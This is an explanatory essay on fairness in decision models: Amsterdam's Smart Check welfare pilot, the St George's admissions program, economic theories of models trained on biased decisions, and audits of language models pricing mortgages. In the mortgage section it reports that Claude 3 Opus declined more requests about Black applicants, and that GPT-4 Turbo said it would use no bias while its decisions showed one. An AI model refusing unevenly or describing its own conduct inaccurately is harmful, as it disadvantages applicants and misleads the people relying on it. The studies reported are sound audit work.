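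Some of the gap between men and women may have been chance. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, which is 22% more. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged a larger share of both groups, the same 22% difference would be less likely to arise by chance.

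The employees who checked the flags may also have contributed to the change in the model's measured bias. A flag counted as wrong when an employee decided that the application hadn't deserved an investigation, so if employees had become more lenient towards Dutch applicants or women, the measured bias would have changed even if the model had behaved as before.

Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The accounts may differ because, according to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two methods on the same applications. Lighthouse's account of the model's performance is better supported, because Lighthouse published the totals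 behind it. "Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias result, given the size of the gap and the small pilot.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because of the pilot's inconclusive results. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, though he wanted another year or so to improve the model. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have struggled to justify continuing after a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

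### Does reducing one disparity always increase another?

Lighthouse compares the city's difficulties to whack-a-mole. It writes that if the groups' base rates differ, reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". It says that narrowing the gap in false positive rates must widen the gap in the share of people flagged, the gap in the share of flags that are wrong, or both.

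The impossibility theorem rules out a model with no gaps at all, unless prediction is perfect, but when a model's gaps are large, it may still be possible to reduce all of them. The next table starts from the first version of Smart Check and gives the gaps between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in percentage points. In the second column, the model makes half as many mistakes of each kind in each group. In the third, the city cancels one in five flags on non-Dutch applicants, chosen at random.

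| Gap in | First version | Half the mistakes | One in five flags cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 15.6 | 7.9 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 6.3 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| FPR | 18.0 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| FNR | 14.8 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| Positive labels among people not flagged | 11.9 | 5.8 | 14.6 |

Better prediction reduces every gap in the table, but it requires better data or more informative inputs, which the city might not have been able to get. The lottery doesn't require better prediction, and its results also contradict Lighthouse's more specific claim. It halves the gap in FPR and reduces the gap in the share flagged, while the share of flags that are wrong stays the same in both groups.

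The lottery widens the gap in the last row, which Lighthouse doesn't discuss. It also misses more of the non-Dutch applications that deserved an investigation, and treats people differently because of their nationality, which the city would have found hard to defend in court. So the whack-a-mole comparison reasonably describes what happened in Amsterdam, and what often happens when developers adjust a model without improving it, though it isn't a mathematical law.

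The city's criterion conflicts with the others less than Lighthouse implies. It compares the false positive share, the proportion of each group that is wrongly flagged, which equals the share flagged multiplied by the share of flags that are wrong. If the model flags 35% of each group and 20% of those flags are wrong, it wrongly flags 7% of each group, whatever the base rates. Demographic parity, predictive parity and the city's criterion would all hold. The false positive rates would still differ, at about 13% for Dutch applicants and 17% for the others. The first version of the model was not accurate enough for this, as at least a third of its flags were wrong in each group.

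### Caseworkers and welfare recipients

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organizations rarely do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the reverse of the first model's pattern. So the model had not simply copied the biases of the first screening, although it learned from cases that screening had selected. Lighthouse judged the first version more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers, and the reweighted version substantially fairer than the caseworkers until the pilot.

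When the city stopped the pilot, it returned to screening by caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, points out that this was also a choice to use a biased process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why we hold AI to a higher standard than people. One possible reason is that a model repeats the same mistake across every application, while caseworkers' mistakes may partly cancel out. But the bias the city measured in its caseworkers is what remained after any cancelling out, so this difference doesn't justify ignoring it.

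The city has been slow to address this bias. The City of Amsterdam's 2024 draft letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, says that bias can't be prevented because everybody has it. It describes existing safeguards, such as having a second person check every decision, and announces a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would show how often people whom nobody suspected have a problem in their application. Past investigations can't show that, and without it the city can't calculate a reliable false positive rate for its caseworkers or for any model.

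Welfare recipients had opposed Smart Check from the beginning. In late 2021 the city presented it to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives. The council's objections persuaded the developers to use fewer inputs and to remove age. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the project, saying it "affects the fundamental rights of citizens". It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that processing every applicant's personal data to find them was disproportionate. It also objected to the lack of democratic control. The city went ahead, and informed its elected councillors only in the month it had planned to start the pilot.

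A different fairness criterion could not have met these objections. The Participation Council rejected any model for this purpose, whereas participants in the experiments described earlier usually chose between models. Council member Anke van der Vliet did not defend the caseworkers either, and said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, and with the paperwork and distrust that recipients faced. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. People flagged by mistake would then receive an offer of help they didn't need. Ben Green recommends this kind of change in consequences.

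### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, after Smart Check had ended. The Act applies its strictest rules for permitted systems to those it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits (Annex III), so a model like Smart Check would very probably count.

Under the Act, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the developer of a high-risk system must have procedures for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Amsterdam built Smart Check itself, so the city would have had to meet this requirement.

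The Act doesn't specify a fairness criterion. A city could test for equal false positive shares, equal error rates or predictive parity, but the Act doesn't specify which to prefer when they conflict. Technical standards might give more guidance, and developers who follow the official ones can presume they comply with the corresponding rules. But according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

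EU privacy law restricts the processing of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion and health, which makes it hard to check whether a model disadvantages people on those grounds. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 4a*, added in 2026, lets developers process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. Developers must protect the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Outside auditors would therefore still have to send their tests to the organization that holds the data, as Lighthouse did.

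Article 4a extends this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, but it doesn't require them to look for bias. Amsterdam could test for bias by nationality, gender or age without the new permission, because these are not on the list of sensitive data, but it would need the permission to test by ethnic origin.

The duties for systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a week before that date the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the standards were late. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city that introduced a welfare model before December 2027 and left it unchanged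 could therefore use it until August 2030 without the Act requiring a check for bias, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

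## St George's medical school and models trained on human decisions

Amsterdam's model learned from its staff's judgements but ended up with different biases from the caseworkers. From 1982, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened every applicant with a program that copied human decisions much more closely. Economists have since worked out when a model trained on biased decisions preserves, reduces or even reverses the bias, which depends on what the label records and why people decided as they did.

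### The program that copied the selectors

In the 1980s St George's had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places. Assessors read the written applications and rejected about three-quarters of them. Roughly 70% of those interviewed received an offer, so most rejections happened at the first screening. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and an assessor himself, thought a computer could do this screening. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues screened applicants in the 1970s and wrote a program to mimic them. He wanted to save time and hoped a program would be more consistent than a group of people.

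Franglen worked out the rules himself, whereas a modern model would learn its weights from the data, but both would be trying to reproduce the selectors' decisions. In 1979 the school had both the program and the panel grade the applicants. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, gives the correlation between the two sets of grades as 90–95%. IEEE Spectrum reports instead that the grades agreed 90–95% of the time. This is a different claim, because two sets of grades can be highly correlated even if one is consistently lower.

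The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth and classed each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". The Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's Race Relations Act, found in an inquiry that a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score and that women lost three points on average.

Some staff had noticed the rules earlier, during an internal review. Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions and would make only a marginal difference. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Burke and Collier, took the matter to the Commission, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988. Four days later, according to Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988), the government told Parliament that the school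 accepted the findings and had revised its admissions procedures.

The Commission estimated that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 applicants a year purely because of their sex or race. That is 3% of 2,000 applicants, which may be what Franglen meant by marginal. But only about 500 people a year got an interview, and if 70% of the 60 would have received an offer, the program kept about 42 people a year from getting a place at the school. The Commission chose not to serve a formal notice on St George's. The school tried to contact the people affected and offered places to three of them.

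According to Lowry and Macpherson, Franglen's program reproduced the selectors' bias and added none of its own. That is probably mostly right, but the agreement figure doesn't prove it. Even if the program and the panel agreed on 95% of 2,000 applicants, they would disagree on 100, more than the 60 people in question. If most of those 100 were women or had foreign names, the program could have been much harsher on those groups than the panel was.

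St George's also had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, and Lowry and Macpherson wondered what was happening at the other schools. In *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995) followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. Applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted, after adjusting for qualifications. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to the names.

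The Commission criticized the staff as well as the program. Many staff did not know what the program contained, and those who did had failed to report the bias. The Commission recommended that everyone who uses such a program find out what is in it, and that no one person have sole charge of any stage of selection. It also wanted the application form to ask about racial origin, because the share of minority students at a school is hard to interpret without knowing their share among the applicants, and nobody had been collecting that figure.

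### Why a perfect copy passes the tests

Suppose 100 people in Group A and 100 in Group B apply to a school, and 50 in each group are qualified, meaning they would complete the course. The selectors admit 45 qualified people from Group A, 30 qualified people from Group B and nobody else. The school then trains a model on these decisions, with a positive label for each applicant the selectors admitted, and the model reproduces every decision.

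| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted by the model | 45 | 30 |
| FPR, against the selectors' decisions | 0% | 0% |
| FNR, against the selectors' decisions | 0% | 0% |
| PPV, against the selectors' decisions | 100% | 100% |
| FPR, against actual qualification | 0% | 0% |
| FNR, against actual qualification | 5/50 = 10% | 20/50 = 40% |
| PPV, against actual qualification | 100% | 100% |
| Qualified people among those rejected | 5/55 = 9% | 20/70 = 29% |

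Like the imaginary bank model that copied prejudiced loan officers, this model predicts the human decisions perfectly, which is an exception to the impossibility theorem. It therefore passes every test that uses those decisions as labels, yet it rejects 10% of the qualified people in one group and 40% in the other.

The PPV is 100% whichever label we use. If the school followed up its students, it would find that everyone it had admitted from either group did well. The follow-up would miss the 25 qualified people who were harmed, because the school didn't admit them.

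A better model would fail the same tests. Suppose the files show who is qualified, and the school deletes everything that could reveal an applicant's group. The selectors admitted 75 of the 100 qualified people, so the model gives each of them a score of 0.75 and, with a cut-off of 0.5, admits all of them in both groups. But if the selectors' decisions are treated as correct, the model's FPR is 9% in Group A and 29% in Group B, and its PPV is 90% in Group A and 60% in Group B. An auditor who had only those decisions would reject this model, even though it is fair, and approve the biased one.

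### When a copy is better than the original

Franglen had good reason to hope that a program would be more consistent than people. Mullainathan writes that in American courts different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that a single judge's decisions vary from day to day. Psychologists call this variation noise. A defendant's file doesn't record the judge's mood, so a model trained on past decisions learns what judges usually decide in such cases and produces that decision every time.

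Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who had worked together on the impossibility theorem, tested this with three other researchers in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Using records of bail decisions in New York City, they trained one model, which they called the predicted judge, to predict which defendants the judges would release. They then imagined releasing defendants in order, starting with those predicted to be most likely to be released, until the release rate matched that of the real judges. The predicted judge did better than the judges it had learned from. Whatever the judges noticed in court that wasn't in the file seems to have misled them more than it helped. A model trained to predict defendants' behaviour directly did better still.

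Averaging removes only errors that vary. If most judges make the same mistake about the same kind of defendant, the model will learn it. There is evidence of such mistakes. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* reports an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic errors in predicting defendants' misconduct from characteristics such as race.

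Even when the errors do vary, the result depends on how the organization uses the scores. In the admissions example, suppose that nothing in the files explains why the selectors turned down some of the qualified people. A qualified applicant simply has a 90% chance of admission in Group A and a 60% chance in Group B. The model can't copy the individual rejections, so it gives qualified people scores of 0.9 or 0.6 according to their group. What happens next varies a great deal:

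- If the school admits everyone above 0.5, it takes all the qualified people in both groups and the bias disappears.
- If the school has only 75 places and fills them from the top, it takes all 50 qualified people in Group A and 25 in Group B. It now rejects none of the qualified people in one group and half of those in the other, which is worse than the selectors did.
- If the selectors had been harsher, and had admitted only 40% of the qualified people in Group B, a cut-off of 0.5 would exclude the whole group.

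St George's could offer only a limited number of interviews, so it was more like the second case. Scoring applicants consistently did not protect those who started 15 points behind.

### Learning from recruiters' lapses

Employers usually have records of which candidates their recruiters chose and which of those passed the interview. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) shows how recruiters' inconsistency can make these records useful.

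In the model, a recruiter chooses one of two candidates to interview. Suppose one went to an elite college and has a 30% chance of passing, and the other went to an ordinary college and has a 60% chance. The recruiter is biased towards the elite college but sometimes picks the other candidate for no good reason. The company records only whether each candidate got an offer, so a candidate who was never interviewed looks like one who failed. The company then trains an algorithm on these records and always interviews the type of candidate with the higher offer rate.

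| How often the recruiter picks the ordinary college | Offer rate, ordinary college | Offer rate, elite college | Whom the model picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 30% | Always the elite college |
| 20% of the time | 0.2 × 60% = 12% | 0.8 × 30% = 24% | Always the elite college |
| 40% of the time | 0.4 × 60% = 24% | 0.6 × 30% = 18% | Always the ordinary college |

With no lapses, the model repeats the recruiter's choices exactly. With a few, it makes matters worse, because candidates from the ordinary college lose the 20% of interviews they used to get. With enough of them, the model corrects the bias. If q is how often the recruiter picks the better candidate, and p₁ and p₀ are the chances that the better and the worse candidate would pass, the model picks the better one when

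q × p₁ > (1 − q) × p₀.

In this example, q has to be above one-third. If the chances of passing were 90% and 10%, q would only have to be above one-tenth, so the most damaging prejudices need the fewest lapses to correct. Some bias remains in the scores even when the model picks the right person. In the last row of the table, the better candidate is twice as likely to pass but has an offer rate only a third higher.

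A close fit to the recruiter's past choices is therefore a bad sign. In the first row, the model's choices match the recruiter's every time, and in the last row only 40% of the time. Developers normally treat close agreement as evidence that a model works, as St George's did. The correlation of 90–95% meant that the selectors were predictable, so a program could learn little from them except their habits.

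The argument holds only if the recruiters' lapses are unrelated to how good the candidate is, there are plenty of records, and the interviews are reasonably fair. If prejudiced interviewers passed only 25% of the candidates from the ordinary college, the model would favour the elite college no matter how erratic the recruiters were.

Cowgill also ran an experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company trained a model on several hundred thousand past applications, labelled by whether the candidate had received an offer. The model did not use names or demographic data. It scored about 40,000 new applicants and approved roughly 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10%. Some of the 800, chosen by a virtual coin toss, got an interview automatically, and people screened the others as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

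The model was trained on the company's own biased records, yet recruiters would have rejected about 30% of the people it approved, most often for lack of qualifications. When these people were interviewed anyway, 37% passed. They were 14% more likely to pass than candidates chosen by both the model and the recruiters. They also included more women, members of racial minorities, and people from non-elite colleges or without a referral.

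This is the best evidence that a copy can improve on the original, but it comes from one job at one company. The experiment only added interviews, so nobody could lose one because of the model. The label was also partly an independent check on the recruiters, because the interviewers were other employees, and St George's program had no such check. Cowgill attributes the gains to candidates whom recruiters had judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts. However, the 2020 draft's section on the role of noise has a heading but no text.

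### When the bias reverses

In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) describe how a model trained only on how well the selected people did can favour a group more when the selectors were more prejudiced against it.

Suppose that all the applicants to a school have the same grades, but the selectors also form an impression of them that nobody writes down. A third of each group make a strong impression, and 90% of them would succeed. A third make a moderate impression, and 60% would succeed. The rest make a weak impression, and 30% would. The selectors admit anyone from Group A with at least a moderate impression, but from Group B they take only the strong ones. The scores a model learns depend on the label:

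| What the model learns to predict | Score for Group A | Score for Group B |
|---|---|---|
| The selectors' decision | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Success, counting rejected applicants as failures | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Success, among admitted applicants only | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Correct score | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A model trained on either of the first two labels reproduces the prejudice. Training on the third label reverses it, because the few people admitted from Group B had to be exceptional, and the model predicts similar success for the whole group.

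Rambachan and Roth prove that this happens when the outcome is known only for people who were selected, the selectors hold one group to a higher standard, they see something informative that is missing from the data, and the outcome is measured fairly. If teachers marked down students from Group B, the reversal could vanish. The reversal also depends on the kind of prejudice. If the selectors had used the same standard for both groups but randomly rejected half of the Group B applicants who met it, the admitted students would have been equally good in both groups, and the model would have scored both at 0.75.

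The basic result also assumes that the model knows each person's group or can work it out from other data. Without that information, the effect can go in either direction. A model that can infer race from a surname may therefore favour the group that the selectors held back, which is the opposite of what people commonly fear.

The reversal does not guarantee fairness. The score of 0.90 for Group B is further from the truth than the 0.75 for Group A, and the prejudice caused the error. The same logic also works against affirmative action. If selectors had admitted people from Group B on a lower standard, those students would have done worse on average, and the model would have given later applicants from the group lower scores.

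To test whether the effect appears in realistic data, Rambachan and Roth used records of more than 350,000 police searches in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They hid the officers' stated reasons for each search from the model, to stand in for the unrecorded impression. They then created artificial bias by deleting searches that looked unlikely to find anything, but set a lower bar for keeping searches of Black people. As the bias grew, a model trained on whether searches found contraband put fewer Black people in the riskier half, while models trained on the other two labels put more of them there. The simulation shows that the theory holds up in messy data, but it can't show that real officers are biased in the way the theory requires, because the researchers created the bias themselves.

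Cowgill's label counts everyone without an offer as a failure. This is the label in the second row of the table, which Rambachan and Roth prove inherits bias. Their result is compatible with Cowgill's because the comparisons are different. Rambachan and Roth compare models trained on the decisions of more and less prejudiced people, and find that more prejudice makes the model harsher. Cowgill compares a model with the people it would replace. In the example with the two colleges, a more biased recruiter produces a worse model, but the model trained on the recruiter with frequent lapses is still less biased than that recruiter.

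The two theories disagree more seriously about what people know that the data don't record. Cowgill's theory assumes this is pure noise, while Rambachan and Roth's requires it to be informative. The predicted judge supports Cowgill's assumption for bail in New York. For a medical school that interviews its applicants, I expect a mixture of noise and useful information, in which case neither theory clearly predicts which way the model will lean.

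### The missing outcomes of rejected applicants

The school did not know how the applicants it rejected would have done, which makes these issues harder to sort out. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the same decisions the system is supposed to improve.

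In the example of the perfect copy, the school knows that it admitted 45 people from Group A and 30 from Group B and that all of them succeeded. This fits the earlier assumption that each group had 50 qualified people. It fits just as well if Group B had only 33, in which case the selectors turned away about 10% of the qualified people in each group and treated the groups equally. Without further assumptions, the number of qualified people in Group B could be anything from 30 to 100, and more records of the same kind would not narrow that range.

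The most direct remedy is to accept some rejected people at random. If the school had ten times as many applicants, it would reject 550 from Group A and 700 from Group B. Suppose it then admitted 100 of the rejected people from each group by lottery. About 9 from Group A and 29 from Group B would succeed, which implies that the school had rejected about 50 qualified people from Group A and 200 from Group B. It could then work out that its selectors were turning away 10% of the qualified applicants in Group A and 40% in Group B. Cowgill's coin toss did something similar for interviews, and Amsterdam's planned random checks would do so for welfare. A lottery would be expensive for a medical school, since most of the extra students would fail. Random interviews would cost less, but they would show only what the interviewers thought of the applicants.

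Differences between selectors can sometimes provide the same evidence as a lottery. Suppose applications from Group B are assigned at random to a strict selector or a lenient one. Out of 100 applications each, the strict selector admits 30 people, all qualified, and the lenient one admits 45, of whom 42 are qualified. Random assignment gave them similar applicants, so the strict selector must have rejected at least about 12 qualified people. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and their colleagues used differences of this kind between New York's judges to evaluate their models. The method provides no information about the people whom even the most lenient selector rejects, and these people matter most if every selector is prejudiced.

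A paired audit doesn't need data on outcomes. The auditor submits the same application twice, changing only the name, and compares the results. Auditing human selectors takes many pairs, because their decisions vary even when the applications are identical. With a fixed program like Franglen's, one pair is enough to show the points lost on that application. The audit can't find qualified people who lose out for other reasons, such as a rule that doesn't mention a group but happens to be harder on it.

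It also doesn't show whether a school should go back to human selectors. Cowgill proves that the weight a model gives to a trait can be a poor guide to whom the model helps or harms. A program that takes 15 points off for a foreign name still helps those applicants if the panel had been taking off 20. To find out, the school has to have the panel and the program grade the same applications, then compare the gaps between groups. St George's had done most of this by 1979, when it had both sets of grades for the same applicants and only had to break them down by name and sex.

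## Language models asked to approve mortgages

Unlike St George's program, which copied one panel of selectors, a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from the writing of millions of people, most of whom have never decided a loan application. Economists have asked such models to decide whether to approve mortgages and to set interest rates, using applications that differ only in the applicant's race. Most of the 2023 and 2024 models they tested gave Black applicants worse terms.

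### Learning from text instead of repayments

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024, revised August 2025) describes how these models learn. Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text, such as web pages and books. The model predicts each word from the words before it, and training adjusts the model to bring its predictions closer to what people wrote. In a second stage, people write or rate answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer, partly to reduce bias.

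A language model is an imitating model because its labels are people's words and ratings. A credit model trained on loan outcomes learns whether borrowers repaid, so if it overestimates the risk of a group that gets loans, the repayment records will show the error. Ordinary text contains no such check. A prejudiced forum post and a newspaper article condemning prejudiced banks may both put "Black" close to "denied", and a model could learn the association from either.

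The text also includes the fair-lending laws. Bowen and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, whether it would discriminate when evaluating loans. It answered that it would use objective criteria and disregard personal characteristics.

### A thousand applications in six versions

In a paired audit, Bowen and colleagues took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, listing the applicant as Black or white with a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. Everything else stayed the same, including income, debts and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. The model had to approve or reject each application and pick an interest rate between 3% and 10%.

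The test, run in April 2024, covered eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Gaps in interest rates are in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Extra interest for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 37 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | 87% | 9 |
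| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 96% | 87% | 35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 97% | 96% | 19 |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 84% | 74% | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 100% | 100% | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 99% | 99% | 24 |

All eight models recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, but three had no clear gap in approvals. An auditor who checked only approvals would have passed Llama 3 70B, which added about a quarter of a percentage point to Black applicants' rates.

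The figures for Claude 3 Opus understate the difference because it often declined to answer when the applicant was Black. It answered 74% of requests about Black applicants and nearly all requests about white applicants. If a lender treated refusals as rejections, Opus would have approved about 55% of Black applicants and 84% of white ones.

Most of the detailed results are for GPT-4 Turbo. Its approval gap was 8.5 percentage points at an average credit score and 13.3 points at a score of 654, one standard deviation lower. At that lower score, a Black applicant's interest rate was about 47 basis points higher, which adds about $35,700 in interest over 30 years on an average loan of $334,000. The gaps were also larger for applicants with heavier debts or smaller deposits.

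GPT-4 Turbo treated applicants whose race wasn't stated almost as well as white applicants. Adding "white" to the application raised the approval rate by 0.8 points, while adding "Black" lowered it by 7.7 points. Hispanic applicants did slightly worse than those with no stated race. In separate tests, 70-year-olds got fewer approvals and higher interest rates than 30-year-olds, and results for men and women did not differ significantly.

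Bowen and colleagues also convert the gaps into credit-score points. For GPT-4 Turbo, 61 extra points raised the chance of approval by 4.3 percentage points, so a Black applicant would need a score about 120 points higher to have the same chance as a white one. Across models, the average gap was about 52 points for approval and 22 for interest.

The percentages in the table are a better guide to what applicants would experience than the 52-point figure. That figure leaves out Llama 3 8B, which approved everybody, and averages results that range from about 120 points down to roughly zero for GPT-4. The measure also rises when credit scores have little effect on a model's decisions. Claude 3 Sonnet has a higher result (roughly 75 credit-score points) than the 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo (about 67), even though its approval gap is one percentage point and GPT-3.5 Turbo's is 32.

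### Names and cities

Lenders would rarely tell a model an applicant's race, but they might well include a name or an address. Bowen and colleagues therefore replaced race with names that more than 80% of people in an earlier survey perceived as Black or as white. GPT-4 Turbo approved applicants with Black names 1.3 percentage points less often than those with white names and charged them 10 basis points more in interest. These gaps are 15% to 29% as large as the gaps when race was stated.

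In another version, the application named the city with either the highest or the lowest share of Black residents in the applicant's state. The interest rate was 6 basis points higher for the city with more Black residents, and approvals did not differ significantly. City is a weak signal of race in much of the country; in twelve states, the two cities' shares of Black residents differed by less than five percentage points.

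Names and cities can also suggest wealth or class, so these tests don't isolate race as cleanly as the first one. But the applications already stated the applicant's income, debts and credit score, so a name adds less information.

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) used applicants' universities to signal race, comparing Howard University, a historically Black institution, with Brigham Young University. Five open models from mid-2024, given a full financial profile, charged Howard graduates 1 to 16 basis points more. However, Brigham Young's students are almost all members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so the comparison mixes race with religion.

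### Telling the model to use no bias

Bowen and colleagues then tried to reduce these gaps by adding the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each of the two questions. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap disappeared at every credit score, and its interest rate gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points.

The instruction also lowered interest rates for both groups, by about 11 basis points for white applicants and 32 for Black applicants. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law worked less well, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest-rate gap.

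These results come from one model that was given the applicant's race. Bowen and colleagues did not test whether the instruction also removes the smaller penalty when only a name suggests that the applicant is Black, which is the situation a lender is more likely to face.

Cook and Kazinnik suspect that such instructions hide bias without removing it. Some of their results depended heavily on the prompt's wording. They gave Mistral v0.3, one of the five models, only a credit score and the applicant's race. It charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than white applicants when told it was a white loan officer, and 37 basis points less when told it was a Black one. With a full financial profile, it charged Black applicants more in both roles, by 14 basis points as a white officer and 7 as a Black one.

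The researchers prefer to counteract the influence of race inside the model, by adding numbers to its internal calculations. This reduced the gap in loan terms by about a third on average and by up to 70% in the worst cases. The method isn't clearly better than the one-sentence instruction, which cut GPT-4 Turbo's interest gap by 60%, though the two studies used different models. It also requires access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI don't give their customers.

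A bias that does not affect decisions does not harm applicants, but it might affect them again when somebody rewrites the prompt. A lender that relies on an instruction to keep bias out of its decisions should therefore repeat the paired audit after every change to the prompt.

### Are the models copying lenders?

If lenders treated Black applicants worse, a model might have learned to do the same. To check, Bowen and colleagues matched 1,000 mortgages from 2022 with records that included the borrowers' real credit scores. They compared the rates lenders had charged with the rates GPT-4 Turbo recommended when it was and wasn't told the borrower's true race. The table shows how much higher the rates were for Black borrowers, in basis points. The second column adjusts for credit score, debts and the size of the loan relative to the property's value.

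| | Before adjusting for risk | After adjusting for risk |
|---|---|---|
| Real lenders | 15 | 3 (not significant) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race withheld | 30 | 5.5 (not significant) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race stated | 68 | 43 |

Without the borrower's race, GPT-4 Turbo set rates that rose and fell with the lenders' rates and predicted missed payments, mainly because they followed the credit score. When given the borrower's race, it added a penalty that the lenders' prices didn't contain. This is good evidence that the model was not copying the lenders of 2022.

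Bowen and colleagues add that the penalty would not have increased profits, because Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates. The evidence for this is thin. The averages they report imply that the sample had only about 55 Black borrowers. About 10% of all borrowers fell behind at some point. After adjusting for risk, the figures are compatible with Black borrowers falling behind anywhere from 6 percentage points more often than others to 11 points less often. The sample also contains only loans that lenders approved, so it can't reveal bias in rejections.

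A much larger study, the Philadelphia Fed working paper *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024), examined rejections among nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders rejected 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white ones. Almost all these lenders had first run the application through an automated system that uses data on past loans to estimate the risk of default and is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood. The lenders then made their own decisions, and were often stricter than the system.

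Adjusting for the automated recommendation reduced the racial gap in rejections from 9 percentage points to 4.3. Adjusting for credit scores, debts and other details reduced it to 2. This remaining gap may overstate discrimination. The automated systems, which aren't given applicants' race, also recommended rejecting Black applicants 1.5 points more often than white applicants who looked identical in the data, so the data must be missing some risk factors. The most lenient lenders had almost no unexplained gap.

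GPT-4 Turbo's gap of 8.5 points between identical applicants is therefore at least four times the unexplained gap among human lenders. It is close to the 8 points that an earlier study found among lenders in the early 1990s, but this is probably a coincidence. GPT-4 had no approval gap and GPT-3.5 Turbo had one of 32 points, although all three models presumably learned from similar text. The models may have absorbed descriptions of how banks used to behave, but nobody has traced the penalty to particular texts.

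If lenders had followed the race-blind automated systems exactly, the gap in rejection rates would still have been about 9 percentage points, because Black applicants had credit scores about 40 points lower on average and larger debts relative to income. These systems would fail demographic parity but pass a paired audit, which compares applicants with the same finances.

### Equal approvals, with race still inside the model

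Later tests have found smaller racial gaps in approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave 1,500 pairs of invented applications to Gemma 3 12B, a Google model from 2025. The applications in each pair differed only in a name that suggested a Black or a white applicant. Gemma approved 27.27% of the applicants with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names, a difference of two applications. With this many pairs, Gemma's true gap is very unlikely to be as large as the 1.3 points found for names in GPT-4 Turbo.

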